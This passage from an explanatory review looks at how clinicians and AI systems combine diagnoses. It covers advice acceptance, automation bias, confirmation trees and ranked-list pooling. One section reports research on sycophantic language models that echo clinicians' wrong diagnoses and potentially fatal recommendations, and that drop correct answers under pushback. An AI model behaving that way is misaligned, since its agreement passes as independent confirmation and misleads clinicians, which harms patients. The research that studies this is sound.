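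Acceptance rates of 34% and 20% give a d′ of 0.43 and a c of 0.63, which indicate weak discrimination and a marked reluctance to accept advice. The table applies the formula to the same clinician (80%) and AI (85%) with other values.

| How the clinician handles disagreement | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects all advice | 0% | 0% | 80.0% |
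| Average rates from the ten datasets | 34% | 20% | 83.4% |
| Same discrimination, no bias (c = 0) | 58% | 42% | 85.0% |
| Same discrimination, best possible bias (c = −0.81) | 85% | 72% | 85.7% |
| Accepts all advice | 100% | 100% | 85.0% |
| Better discrimination (d′ = 1.5), no bias | 77% | 23% | 90.4% |

Telling this clinician to trust the AI more would raise their performance to just above the AI's. To do much better than the AI, the clinician has to get better at recognising when it is wrong.

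The best response bias depends on who is more accurate. In the hotel review data, where the task was to spot fake reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time and people only 51%, so accepting more advice would have helped them a great deal. When the human is more accurate, some reluctance to accept advice is appropriate. But people don't seem to adjust this way. Berger and colleagues found no systematic difference in discrimination or bias between people who were good at a task and people who were bad at it.

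Explaining the AI's answer did not consistently improve discrimination. Across the four datasets that included explanations, neither measure changed in a consistent direction, and expert dermatologists were no more accurate with explained advice than with plain advice.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In the formula, it appears as a high F. The average response bias in the ten datasets was towards rejecting too much, but automation bias can still do harm. In the worked example, the clinician gave up a right answer in 24 of 1,000 cases. The formula also assumes that the clinician forms an opinion before considering the advice, so it doesn't cover somebody who glances at the AI's mark and moves on without ever disagreeing with it. Berger and colleagues think this risk is greatest when people are short of time and know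 that the AI is usually better than they are. They also warn that clinicians who rely on the AI may lose the skill they need to check it.

Automation bias and useful acceptance can occur together, as a study of pathologists shows. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Majority Voting of Doctors Improves Appropriateness of AI Reliance in Pathology*, asked 32 pathology professionals, from medical students to specialists, to find dividing cells in 48 images of brain tumours. They did this unaided and then, at least three months later, with an AI system that drew boxes around suspected dividing cells. When a participant had been wrong unaided and the AI was right, the final answer was right 77.9% of the time. When the participant had been right and the AI was wrong, the final answer was right 73.5% of the time, and participants followed the wrong advice in the other 26.5% of cases.

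These pathologists accepted wrong advice more often than the people in Berger's datasets, but they also accepted correct advice far more often. Their discrimination comes to about 1.4, with almost no response bias. If the clinician in the worked example had these acceptance rates, accuracy would be 90.1%, well above the AI alone. These figures may overstate the AI's influence because some corrections may have come from memory. After the unaided round, each participant received a report of their own errors, and the second round used the same images, flipped or rotated.

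To prevent automation bias, the website also warned users to rely on their own judgement and offered an explanation for every box. Of the 29 participants who used the AI regularly, 14 never opened an explanation, and those that were opened stayed open for about four seconds on average. Without being told to, eight of the 29 kept the boxes hidden most of the time and switched them on briefly to check each image. Some designers go further and force users to think before they can accept advice. Gu and colleagues warn that this may make doctors averse to the AI and lead them to reject correct advice as well.

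### Comparisons with the better of human and AI

In the worked example, the advised clinician does better than the unaided one but worse than the AI. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reports the same pattern on average across 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the findings mostly concern AI as an advisor.

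They expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which makes experiments with different scoring scales comparable. People with AI did better than people without it (g = 0.64). But they did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), so on average there was no complementarity. This baseline is slightly too high, because chance tends to inflate the higher of two measured scores.

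The result depended strongly on whether the human or the AI performed better alone. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). When the human was better, the combination did better than either alone (g = 0.46). In one of the pooled studies, people received the same kind of advice on different tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55%, the AI 73% and people with the AI 69%. On identifying birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI 73% and people with the AI 90%.

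Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. That may well be true, but the formula produces part of the pattern without it, because people who mostly keep their own answers lose less by doing so when those answers are more accurate than the AI's. If we swap the accuracies in the worked example, so that the clinician is right 85% of the time and the AI 80%, and keep the same acceptance rates, the advised clinician is right 85.7% of the time, slightly more often than either alone.

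These experiments mostly predate chatbots. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to search for the studies and extract the data. The new analysis covers 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people without it (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that also included the AI working alone, people with AI again did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35, interval from −0.52 to −0.18). Hardly any studies appear in both analyses, so the pattern seems to hold for the newer technology too. The researchers checked the AI agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage.

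Explanations from the AI made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis. In the 2026 analysis, AI help improved people's performance over working alone by more when it came with explanations, but the researchers compared different experiments, which may also have differed in other ways. Human-AI combinations also did better in the 2026 analysis when the human and the AI handled different parts of a task.

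Neither analysis is specifically about medicine. The participants included students and online workers as well as doctors, and more than 90% of the variation in results reflected real differences between experiments rather than chance. A hospital can't use an average across such different experiments to predict how its own radiologists will do with a particular system, but the average is a reason to measure the AI alone and the clinicians with and without it.

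### Whether the clinician or the AI answers first

The usual argument for showing the AI's answer only after clinicians have committed to an opinion is that they will at least have considered the case independently. The argument for showing it first is that a good suggestion may be more useful before they have settled on a wrong idea.

In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) compared the two orders in a randomised trial with 70 American doctors and a customised version of OpenAI's language model GPT-4. The doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases about real patients. In the AI-first group, 27 doctors could use the AI from the start. In the AI-second group, 43 doctors answered with ordinary resources such as medical search engines, then pasted the case and their answers into the AI. It returned its own analysis and a summary of where it agreed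 and disagreed with the doctor, who could then revise their answers. Graders marked the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the next steps, without knowing which group each answer came from.

The AI-first group scored 85% and the AI-second group 82%. The difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval from 1.7 points in favour of AI second to 7.6 points in favour of AI first). On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, which matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (interval from 1.1 to 16). This was a secondary result in a small trial, but it does not support the idea that doctors should always answer first.

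Both groups did better than the 75% that doctors scored with ordinary resources. That 75% comes from the AI-second group's first answers, so the group's improvement includes anything the doctors would have gained by looking at the case again without the AI. In the risk-estimation experiment by Centola and colleagues, reconsidering without help accounted for about half of the gain. After seeing the AI's response, doctors in the AI-second group scored higher on the final diagnosis and next steps in 36% of cases, but lower in 8%.

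### Language models that echo the clinician

In the AI-second group, doctors gave their opinions before the AI could influence them, but the AI's opinion was not independent of theirs. Everett and colleagues had instructed the AI to analyse the case before considering the doctor's answers, but the transcripts suggested that it did not. The researchers checked 58 cases, half from each group. When the AI had received the doctor's answers, its own list contained all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases. When it had received only the case, its list contained all three diagnoses from a doctor who had worked on the same case in only 3%.

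Language models are prone to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user whether or not the user is right. Everett and colleagues link this to a training method that rewards answers people like. A clinician can mistake this agreement for independent confirmation. In the worked example, when the clinician and the AI agree independently, they are right 96% of the time. If the AI instead repeats the clinician's answer in half of all cases, they are right only 87% of the time when they agree. They also disagree half as often, so the clinician gets fewer warnings.

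*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 61 difficult published cases, using eight language models in 21 configurations. Each model analysed a case first without notes, then with notes from a simulated expert, whose list of diagnoses included the right one, or from a simulated clinician who had missed it. Whenever a model received notes, its instructions were to make its own analysis.

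On average across the configurations, the model's list included the right diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often with the expert's notes. Some of this gain must be copying, since the notes contained the right answer. With the misleading notes, the list included the right diagnosis 5.4 points less often on average, but the drop varied widely between models. It was 29.8 points for OpenAI's older GPT-4o and almost zero for Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

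The misleading notes also recommended potentially harmful next steps, which clinicians had graded by severity. Over 20 runs of each case, GPT-4o repeated 78% of the potentially fatal recommendations at least once, compared with 11% for Gemini 3 Pro on its high reasoning setting.

A model that resists a clinician's influence, however, may also reject correct advice. The researchers also had the simulated clinician argue with the models. GPT-4o always gave up a wrong diagnosis when the clinician argued for the right one, but it also gave up a right diagnosis 97% of the time when the clinician argued plausibly for a wrong one. The versions of GPT-5 that reason at length before answering gave up right diagnoses only 6% to 7% of the time, but they accepted valid corrections only about 27% of the time. In terms of discrimination and response bias, GPT-4o barely discriminated between the clinician's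 good and bad advice and accepted nearly all of it, while GPT-5 with reasoning was biased towards rejecting advice.

Some simple measures helped. When the notes began with a statement that the clinician was not confident, GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash recovered the accuracy they had lost to misleading notes and still benefited from good ones. Another measure was to run each case 20 times and keep only next steps that appeared in more than half of the runs. This cut the share of potentially fatal recommendations that got through from 32% to 5%, averaged over all configurations, while keeping 73% of the helpful steps. For models that agree too readily, Lopez and colleagues recommend getting the AI's analysis before typing in any opinion. A doctor who also wants to think independently can first write down an answer where the AI can't read it.

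### Votes among clinicians who saw the same advice

If one advised clinician makes too many errors, a service could ask several and take a vote, but they would all receive the same advice. Suppose three clinicians like the one in the worked example see the same AI answer, and each accepts or rejects it independently. When the AI is right, each clinician is right 86.8% of the time and the majority is right 95.2% of the time. When the AI is wrong, these figures fall to 64% and 70.5%. Overall, the majority is right in 91.5% of cases, compared with 89.6% for a majority of three clinicians without advice.

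The advice therefore still helps, but it adds only 1.9 points to the accuracy of a vote of three, compared with 3.4 points for one clinician. When the AI is wrong, the vote is about 19 points less accurate than it would be without advice. By the majority-vote theorem, adding clinicians recovers this lost accuracy only if each accepts less than 37.5% of wrong advice. Above that level, larger groups would be more likely to follow the AI's errors.

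Gu and colleagues simulated such votes by drawing groups of 3 to 27 of their pathologists at random and taking the majority vote of the answers each had given individually with the AI's help. In the table, precision is the share of marked cells that were dividing, and recall, or sensitivity, is the share of dividing cells that the participants found.

| | One doctor | Majority of three | Majority of nine | AI alone |
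|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 0.779 | 0.852 | 0.878 | – |
| Wrong advice rejected | 0.735 | 0.964 | 0.967 | – |
| Precision | 0.824 | 0.902 | 0.934 | 0.961 |
| Recall | 0.817 | 0.843 | 0.850 | 0.841 |

Voting worked mainly by removing false alarms. When the AI wrongly marked a cell, more pathologists marked it too, but usually not more than half of them. Most of the benefit came from the first two extra doctors. Precision improved significantly only with five or more doctors, and recall did not improve significantly at any group size tested (three, five, seven and nine). Even nine doctors advised by the AI had lower precision than the AI alone, with about the same recall.

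The rise in the first two rows overstates how much voting improved the handling of advice, because groups and single doctors were scored on different cells. The score for accepting right advice covers the cells that the doctor, or the majority of the group, got wrong unaided. The score for rejecting wrong advice covers the cells that they got right. If three doctors each rejected wrong advice 73.5% of the time, independently and on the same cells, their majority would reject it about 83% of the time. The reported 96% is probably higher because cells that most doctors judge correctly unaided are easier. Groups of nine accepted right advice only 88% of the time, whereas a majority of nine independent doctors would have accepted it about 97% of the time, probably because the cells that a majority gets wrong unaided are harder.

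Advice can also be a list of possible diagnoses. Blanchard et al. used data from two studies of British general practitioners, some of whom had a decision support system that suggested diagnoses suited to the patient's age, sex and complaint. In one study, 260 doctors worked through written cases on a computer. Individual doctors were right 63% of the time without the list and 69% of the time when it appeared at the start of the consultation. In the other, 30 doctors saw actors playing patients, and the list raised accuracy from 48% to 57%.

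Blanchard's simulated groups combined these individual answers by equal vote. For the written cases, three doctors without the list did about as well as one doctor with it, and larger groups did better. With the actors, even nine doctors without the list did not quite match one doctor with it. In both studies, groups whose members had each seen the list at the start were the most accurate.

In both studies, the benefit of the early list grew with group size, contrary to what the calculation for three clinicians suggests. This is probably because the list helped with some of the deceptive cases, where voting does harm. In the study with actors, voting lowered accuracy in 5 of 12 cases when the doctors had no list and in 2 of 12 when they had one. Only the study with written cases tested a list that arrived after the doctors had entered a preliminary diagnosis. That list also made groups more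 accurate, but its benefit did not grow with group size.

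## Separate judgements, with a second clinician when they disagree

Clinicians who see the same AI advice tend to make the same mistakes, which weakens a vote among them. The hybrid confirmation tree avoids this by keeping the first clinician's judgement separate from the AI's and calling in a second clinician only when the two disagree.

### Accuracy and the number of clinicians

The tree can reach the right answer in three ways. The first clinician and the AI may both be right. The first clinician may be right and the AI wrong, with the second clinician siding with the first. Or the first clinician may be wrong and the AI right, with the second clinician siding with the AI. Berger and colleagues add up the probabilities of these outcomes. If each clinician is right with probability pH and the AI with probability pAI, and their errors are independent, then

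accuracy = pH · pAI + pH · (1 − pAI) · pH + (1 − pH) · pAI · pH

The first clinician judges every case and the second only the disputed ones, so the average number of clinicians per case is 1 plus the probability of a disagreement:

clinicians = 1 + pH · (1 − pAI) + (1 − pH) · pAI

In the earlier example, the clinician is right 80% of the time and the AI 85% of the time. Out of 1,000 cases, both are right in 680. Only the first clinician is right in 120, and the second clinician agrees with the first in 96 of them. Only the AI is right in 170, and the second clinician agrees with it in 136. The total is 680 + 96 + 136 = 912 right answers, and 290 cases need a second clinician.

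| Arrangement | Accuracy | Clinicians per case |
|---|---|---|
| One clinician | 80.0% | 1 |
| One clinician with AI advice (average acceptance rates) | 83.4% | 1 |
| AI alone | 85.0% | 0 |
| Three clinicians voting, the third only if the first two disagree | 89.6% | 2.32 |
| Hybrid confirmation tree | 91.2% | 1.29 |

The tree is a majority vote of three in which the AI takes one clinician's place. Its accuracy minus that of the three-clinician vote is 2 · pH · (1 − pH) · (pAI − pH). The tree is therefore more accurate than the vote if the AI is more accurate than the clinicians, and less accurate if the AI is less accurate. If the AI and the clinicians are equally accurate, the two rules are too, and the tree needs exactly one fewer clinician per case.

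Compared with using the AI alone, this arrangement changes the decision only when both clinicians disagree with the AI. As with the weighted votes earlier, two agreeing clinicians who are each right 80% of the time should overrule the AI only if its accuracy is below 94.1%. Above that, the hospital would get more right answers from the AI alone.

### Errors that nobody checks

The tree gets 88 of the 1,000 cases wrong. In 58 of them, the first clinician and the AI disagreed and the second clinician chose the wrong side. In the other 30, or 3% of all cases, the first clinician and the AI agreed on a wrong answer. The second clinician never sees these 30 cases, so a more accurate one would not help. A sequential vote among clinicians has the same weakness, since its first two members agree on a wrong answer in 4% of cases.

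The 3% holds only if errors are independent. Berger and colleagues model shared errors by treating the first clinician as a leader whose answer the AI and the second clinician each copy in some share of cases. Copying represents anything that leads judges to the same answer, such as a misleading sign on the image. The table applies their model to the same clinicians and AI. Where the AI shares errors with the first clinician, it copies in 25% of cases, and where the clinicians share errors, the second copies the first in 40%. Each judge's own accuracy stays the same.

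| Who shares errors | First clinician and AI both wrong | Cases needing a second clinician | Accuracy of the tree | Accuracy of three clinicians voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 3% | 29% | 91.2% | 89.6% |
| First clinician and AI | 7% | 21% | 88.8% | 89.6% |
| Clinicians with each other | 3% | 29% | 86.7% | 83.5% |
| All of them | 7% | 21% | 85.3% | 83.5% |

(The 83.5% is lower than the 85.8% for three clinicians who all share one judgement in 40% of cases. Here each colleague copies on separate occasions, so a mistaken leader has an ally more often.)

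When the AI shares the first clinician's errors, the mistakes that no second clinician checks more than double, while disputes become less frequent. A hospital that tracked only its tiebreak rate could easily mistake the drop in disputes for an improvement. When the clinicians share errors with each other, the tiebreaker becomes less useful, because a second clinician is right in only 48% of the cases that the first got wrong. These shared errors hurt the vote among clinicians even more, so the tree's lead over it grows.

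Infobae's *El MIT creó un modelo que predice cuándo la IA mejora* (2026) reports MIT research on a similar problem in people who use AI. If they don't know how far the AI's information overlaps with their own, they count the same evidence twice and treat agreement as independent confirmation. The tree has the same problem because it ends the case when the two judges agree, however much they have in common.

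### Six datasets compared with a human vote

Berger and colleagues tested the tree on six existing datasets in which people had answered without AI. For every case, they took each ordered pair of people, put the AI's answer between theirs, applied the rule and averaged the results. They did the same with three-person votes, counting the third person's work only when the first two disagreed.

| Task | People | Gain over a vote of three, in percentage points (95% interval) |
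|---|---|---|
| Melanoma, images taken with a dermatoscope | 157 dermatologists | 10.4 (7.9 to 12.9) |
| Melanoma, ordinary photographs | 145 dermatologists | 8.5 (5.6 to 11.3) |
| Spotting deepfake videos | 132 lay people | 7.9 (3.5 to 12.6) |
| Predicting whether defendants would be rearrested | 400 lay people | 2.3 (1.4 to 3.2) |
| Forecasting world events, first dataset | 111 lay people | 10.4 (8.4 to 12.3) |
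| Forecasting world events, second dataset | 500 lay people | 4.5 (2.8 to 6.3) |

The tree also needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgements than the vote, and it did better than votes among up to 15 people. But the AI alone was more accurate than the tree in all six datasets, including the rearrest data, where the AI was only slightly better than the people.

Correlated errors explain much of this. In five of the six datasets, people agreed with each other more than with the AI, after allowing for the agreement expected by chance given their accuracy. When two people tend to make the same errors, their agreement is a weak reason to overrule the AI. With the 40% copying in the table above, the AI needs an accuracy of only 87.1%, instead of 94.1%, to do better alone than in the tree.

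Earlier reports were more optimistic than the 2026 results. *Confirmation trees*, a 2023 conference paper by Andersen, Analytis and colleagues, reported that the tree outperformed both the experts and the algorithm in diagnosing skin lesions. Berger, Andersen and colleagues (2024), in *In search for complementarity*, narrowed the claim. They found that the tree could beat the algorithm when the people in it were highly skilled, because they tended to disagree with the algorithm on cases it got wrong. Averaged over all participants, the 2026 results show no complementarity. A hospital that would let the AI decide alone loses some accuracy by using the tree, but one that insists on human involvement gains accuracy over a human vote.

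The size of the melanoma gains should be interpreted with some caution. Each set contained 20 melanomas and 80 harmless lesions, so calling every lesion harmless would have been right 80% of the time. Berger and colleagues chose the AI threshold that made the tree most accurate. Accuracy may not be the right target for a cancer diagnosis, because it treats a missed melanoma as no worse than an unnecessary biopsy. To check that they had not simply fitted the threshold to the test cases, they chose it on four fifths of the cases and applied it to the remaining fifth. The gains stayed about the same.

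### Moving the AI's threshold

A hospital that cares more about missed cancers than about false alarms can lower the AI's threshold so that the AI flags more patients. At one extreme, the AI flags everyone. Patients whom the first clinician also flags are then recalled at once and the rest go to the second clinician, so a flag from either clinician is enough for a recall. If the AI instead flags nobody, a recall requires a flag from both clinicians. At either extreme the AI contributes no information, and the tree becomes one of the two simple rules for combining two readers.

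For the settings in between, suppose each reader has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, errors are independent, and 120 of 10,000 women have cancer. The AI's figures are invented.

| AI threshold | AI sensitivity | AI specificity | Cancers missed by the tree | False alarms | Cases needing a second reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags everyone | 100% | 0% | 5 | 963 | 9,410 |
| Low | 95% | 80% | 7 | 212 | 2,300 |
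| Middle | 85% | 95% | 11 | 72 | 973 |
| High | 70% | 99% | 16 | 34 | 629 |
| Flags nobody | 0% | 100% | 43 | 25 | 590 |

Using the low threshold instead of the middle one finds about four more cancers, but it also produces 140 more false alarms and requires 1,327 more readings. Almost all the extra readings are of healthy women, because the AI now flags many whom the first reader has correctly cleared. The choice of threshold therefore also affects how many staff are needed, especially where the disease is rare.

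A vote among three people doesn't allow that choice, so its mix of errors depends on how cautious they are. In each of the six datasets, at least one threshold gave the tree both a higher true positive rate and a lower false positive rate than the human vote. This partly answers the worry about the melanoma results, since trading one kind of error for the other can't improve both rates.

### Ten datasets compared with AI as an advisor

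In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger and colleagues compared the tree with AI as an advisor, using the same ten datasets as the average acceptance rates for advice. These contain more than 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people. The researchers built the trees from answers people gave without AI, then compared the trees' results with answers people gave with AI advice.

The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, with gains ranging from less than half a percentage point to 6.6 points. The pooled gain was 4.45 points (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). More than half of the pooled cases concern the rearrest of offenders, where the gain was 5.8 points. The simple average of the ten gains, which weights each dataset equally, is 3.4 points.

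The tree and the advised clinician give the same answer whenever the first clinician agrees with the AI, so their results differ only in the disputed cases, about a third of the total. When the AI was right, tiebreakers accepted its answer in 71% of disagreements, compared with 34% for advised people. When the AI was wrong, tiebreakers rejected its answer in 47% of disagreements, compared with 80% for advised people.

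That 80% mostly reflects people's habit of keeping their first answer, rather than vigilance. The same habit led them to reject most of the correct advice. A tiebreaker has no earlier answer to defend. The 47% is still worrying, because it is slightly worse than a coin toss. Cases that mislead the AI seem to mislead the second person too.

So the tree protects less well against the AI's mistakes than advice does. When the AI was wrong, the tree was 11.9 points less accurate than people advised by the AI and 17.2 points less accurate than people without AI. The tree was more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time, and in those cases the tree was 10.4 points more accurate than advised people. If these differences stayed fixed, advice would be more accurate than the tree once the AI's accuracy fell below about 53%.

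According to the formulas, advice could also do better without such a fall, but only if the advised clinician chose the right side in disputes with the AI more often than a colleague judging the case afresh. In the worked example, the colleague is right in 80% of disputes and an advised clinician with average acceptance rates is right in 53%. One with the acceptance rates of Gu's pathologists would be right in 76%, close enough to the colleague's rate that a hospital might not want to pay for the second clinician.

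People may also be able to learn when to trust an AI, but most experiments give them little chance to. *Max-Planck-Institut*, a German press report, describes a reanalysis by Berger, Herzog and colleagues of the 74 publications behind an earlier review of human-AI combinations. Participants received feedback on their answers in only 10 of these publications. Where people received both feedback and explanations, the combination tended to do better than the human or the AI alone. The researchers were comparing different studies, so something other than feedback may explain the result. The tree's smallest gain among the ten datasets came from a task in which participants judged beer reviews and learned after each answer whether they had been right.

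The tree was more accurate than advice with explanations in 11 of 16 comparisons, about as accurate in two and less accurate in three. In eight of these comparisons, participants judging beer or book reviews also received feedback, and the tree was still slightly more accurate in seven. The three comparisons in which it was less accurate all involved fake hotel reviews. People on their own did little better than chance on that task, and a tiebreaker who is guessing does not improve accuracy.

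The tree takes up a second clinician's time whenever the first clinician and the AI disagree, which happened in 20% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. *CheXthought* (2026) gives an indication of the rate for newer AI models. On chest X-rays, people disagreed with three recent models, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, in 32.3% of readings, and with each other in 31.8%. The rates varied a good deal with the question. When the question was whether an X-ray showed no abnormality at all, people disagreed with the models in 44.1% of readings and with each other in 26.4%. A hospital that used the tree to clear normal X-rays would therefore need more tiebreaks than the average suggests.

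### Skin lesions and colonoscopy

Four of the ten datasets are medical. In two, dermatologists judged images of skin lesions. In the other two, endoscopists watched 504 video clips from colonoscopies and decided whether each lesion was an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous. The last column shows the number of extra human judgements per extra right answer.

| Dataset | Gain over AI advice, in points (95% interval) | Cases needing a tiebreak | Extra judgements per extra right answer |
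|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, 109 clinicians | 3.3 (1.0 to 5.7) | 33% | 10 |
| Skin lesions, 20 dermatologists | 4.7 (−3.3 to 12.1) | 35% | 7 |
| Colonoscopy, 10 experts | 2.2 (0.9 to 3.5) | 20% | 9 |
| Colonoscopy, 11 non-experts | 1.1 (−0.1 to 2.5) | 25% | 22 |

All four gains are positive, but they average only 2.8 points, and two of the four intervals include zero. The larger gain for skin lesions is the least certain because it comes from a study with only 24 images. Ten extra judgements for one more correct diagnosis may be worthwhile when the diagnosis is melanoma. It is unclear whether there was any gain for the non-expert endoscopists.

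The colonoscopy figures also depend on a scoring decision. Endoscopists and the AI could answer "uncertain", and the researchers counted this as wrong. In a clinic, uncertainty would be a good reason to ask a colleague, but a rule written for two possible answers does not cover it.

### Choosing the tiebreaker

To find out who should break ties, Berger and colleagues took the five studies in which the same people had answered with and without AI. They sorted these people into three equal groups by their accuracy without AI. The table shows how many percentage points people gained or lost when the tree replaced AI advice.

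| First person | Weak tiebreaker | Average tiebreaker | Strong tiebreaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | −1.0 | +9.3 | +17.0 |
| Average | −3.3 | +3.3 | +9.7 |
| Strong | −2.9 | +2.1 | +5.6 |

Everyone would have done better with advice than with a weak tiebreaker. Berger and colleagues therefore suggest that senior clinicians break the ties. Their time is expensive, but they would see only the disputed cases.

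The formula supports this because the order of the clinicians affects the senior's workload but not the accuracy. Suppose a senior clinician is right 90% of the time, a junior 80% and the AI 85%, with independent errors. The tree is right in 94.1% of cases whichever clinician goes first, because it is a majority vote. But the senior judges every case if they go first, and only the 29% where the junior and the AI disagree if they go second.

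The table probably exaggerates the benefit of a strong tiebreaker, because the researchers used the same unaided answers to identify the strong performers and to break the ties. In the larger skin study, each clinician judged only about 14 lesions, so some of the "strong" ones must have been lucky, and the same lucky answers made the tree look better. A hospital that picked tiebreakers on past results and then gave them new cases would probably see a smaller gain.

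### Recombined answers and working clinics

Both 2026 papers recombine answers that people had already given in other studies, and neither is a trial in a clinic. The people whose answers served as tiebreaks did not know that the case was in dispute, but a real tiebreaker would know from being asked, and might be more careful or more inclined to suspect disease as a result. First clinicians might also take less care if they expected a colleague to catch their mistakes, although the colleague would see only the cases where the AI disagreed with the first clinician.

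A hospital would also have to decide what to show the tiebreaker. In the reanalyses, the second person saw only the case. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), the two most senior panels saw both sides' diagnoses before settling 20 cases in which expert panels and language models had disagreed most. A tiebreaker who sees both answers can weigh the reasons for each, but is no longer independent of either. The 71% and 47% come from tiebreakers who saw neither answer, so they don't predict how a panel that saw both would perform.

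Clinicians' judgements may also become less independent of the AI with use. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) followed radiologists after they began using an AI system that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. They disagreed with its positive results less and less often, but when it found no clot, they continued to find one in 2% to 3% of cases. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or begun deferring to it. These radiologists saw the AI's output. The first clinician in a tree does not see it, but one who notices which cases go to a colleague will gradually learn what the AI flags, and may start to flag the same things.

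### Whether a human still decides

Berger and colleagues write that the tree "inherently guarantees human agency and accountability", because at least one human approves every final decision. This must be true in a narrow sense.

But the AI can still have a great deal of control when one human has to approve the decision. Radiologist A would clear the woman with the faint specks on her mammogram, and radiologist B would recall her. If the AI flags her, it disagrees with A, so B reads the mammogram and recalls her. If the AI clears her, it agrees with A, so she is cleared without B seeing the case. A radiologist approves the outcome either way, but the AI determines which outcome it is. This happens whenever the two clinicians would have disagreed, which is 32% of cases if each is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent. Changing the AI's threshold could reverse the decision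 in some of these cases without any clinician changing their mind.

The first clinician also has less control than one who is only advised by the AI and can always reject its answer. In the worked example, the AI and the second clinician together overrule the first in 16% of cases, correctly in 13.6% and wrongly in 2.4%. This loss of control may not matter much for an image that anyone can read, but it matters more if the first clinician has examined the patient and the second has only the file.

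When the first clinician and the AI agree, the clinician has approved a diagnosis without seeing the AI's answer, so they have not checked it. The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI* cites the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails. A first clinician who agrees with the AI on a wrong answer could end up in that position. They can fairly be held responsible for their own reading, but not for the lack of a second one, which the rule requires only when the clinician and the AI disagree.

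The tree protects clinicians' independent judgement better than it protects their control over the outcome. Every clinician in it has to assess the case without the AI, so nobody can simply accept the AI's answer, and everyone keeps practising the skill needed to break a tie.

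## Pooling ranked diagnoses from doctors and language models

The hybrid confirmation tree works for questions with two possible answers, such as whether a lesion is a melanoma. Diagnosing chest pain is more open-ended, because the doctor has to work out which of many diseases is causing it. SNOMED CT, a standard terminology that gives each medical concept its own code, contains more than 83,000 disorders.

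When three doctors each name a different disease, no answer has a majority. A hospital could hold a yes-or-no vote on each disease, but somebody would first have to decide which diseases to vote on, and the right one might not be among them. Counting only first choices also discards information, because doctors often keep a ranked list of possibilities, called a differential diagnosis, and the right answer may be second or third on it.

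Pooling can help with open questions even when most individuals are wrong, because clinicians who are wrong may well name different diseases, whereas on a yes-or-no question they must all give the same wrong answer. Suppose three clinicians are each right 40% of the time, with independent errors. On a yes-or-no question, their majority is right only 35% of the time. On an open question with ten equally likely wrong diagnoses, the group is right 48% of the time if it picks one of the three answers at random when all three disagree.

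### Adding up scores by rank

The first step in pooling several lists is to match every diagnosis to a standard concept, so that different names for one disease count together. Each diagnosis on a list then scores 1/r, where r is its rank on that list, so a first choice earns 1 point, a second choice half a point and a third choice a third of a point. The group's list ranks the concepts by their total points across all the lists.

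Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2024), in *Human-AI collectives produce the most accurate differential diagnoses*, print a case that can serve as an example. A 40-year-old woman has had worsening chest pain for two weeks, with a cough, breathlessness and fever. There has been construction work near her in Ohio, she is wheezing, and her chest X-ray is normal. Suppose she has histoplasmosis, a lung infection from a soil fungus that building work can stir up, and that two doctors and a language model give these (invented) lists:

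| Rank | Points | Doctor A | Doctor B | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Pneumonia | Asthma | Acute bronchitis |
| 2 | 1/2 | Histoplasmosis | Histoplasma infection | Histoplasmosis |
| 3 | 1/3 | Pulmonary embolism | – | Pneumonia |
| 4 | 1/4 | – | – | Pulmonary embolism |
| 5 | 1/5 | – | – | Pericarditis |

A vote on first choices would end in a three-way tie between wrong answers. With the 1/r rule, histoplasmosis wins with 1.5 points, although nobody ranked it first. Without the translation step, "Histoplasma infection" would count as a separate disease, leaving histoplasmosis with only 1 point, and pneumonia would win with 1.33.

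The result also depends on how steeply the points fall with rank. The next table compares the 1/r rule with a 1/r² rule and a rule that gives every listed diagnosis one point.

| Diagnosis | 1/r | 1/r² | Equal points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Histoplasmosis | 1.50 | 0.75 | 3 |
| Pneumonia | 1.33 | 1.11 | 2 |
| Asthma | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Acute bronchitis | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Pulmonary embolism | 0.58 | 0.17 | 2 |
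| Pericarditis | 0.20 | 0.04 | 1 |

The 1/r² rule gives first choices so much weight that histoplasmosis drops to fourth place. Giving every rank equal points puts histoplasmosis first, but it also ties pulmonary embolism, which nobody thought likely, with pneumonia.

If one member is more reliable than the others, the group can multiply that member's points by a weight. With the lists above, giving the model a weight of more than 2 would move its first choice, bronchitis, above histoplasmosis into first place.

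### Groups of two to nine physicians

Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019), in *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, tested the 1/r rule on data from the Human Diagnosis Project (Human Dx), an online platform where doctors and medical students write up cases from their own practice for others to solve. They randomly drew ten people's answers to each of 1,572 cases. The 2,069 participants were mostly trainees, and about a fifth were medical students.

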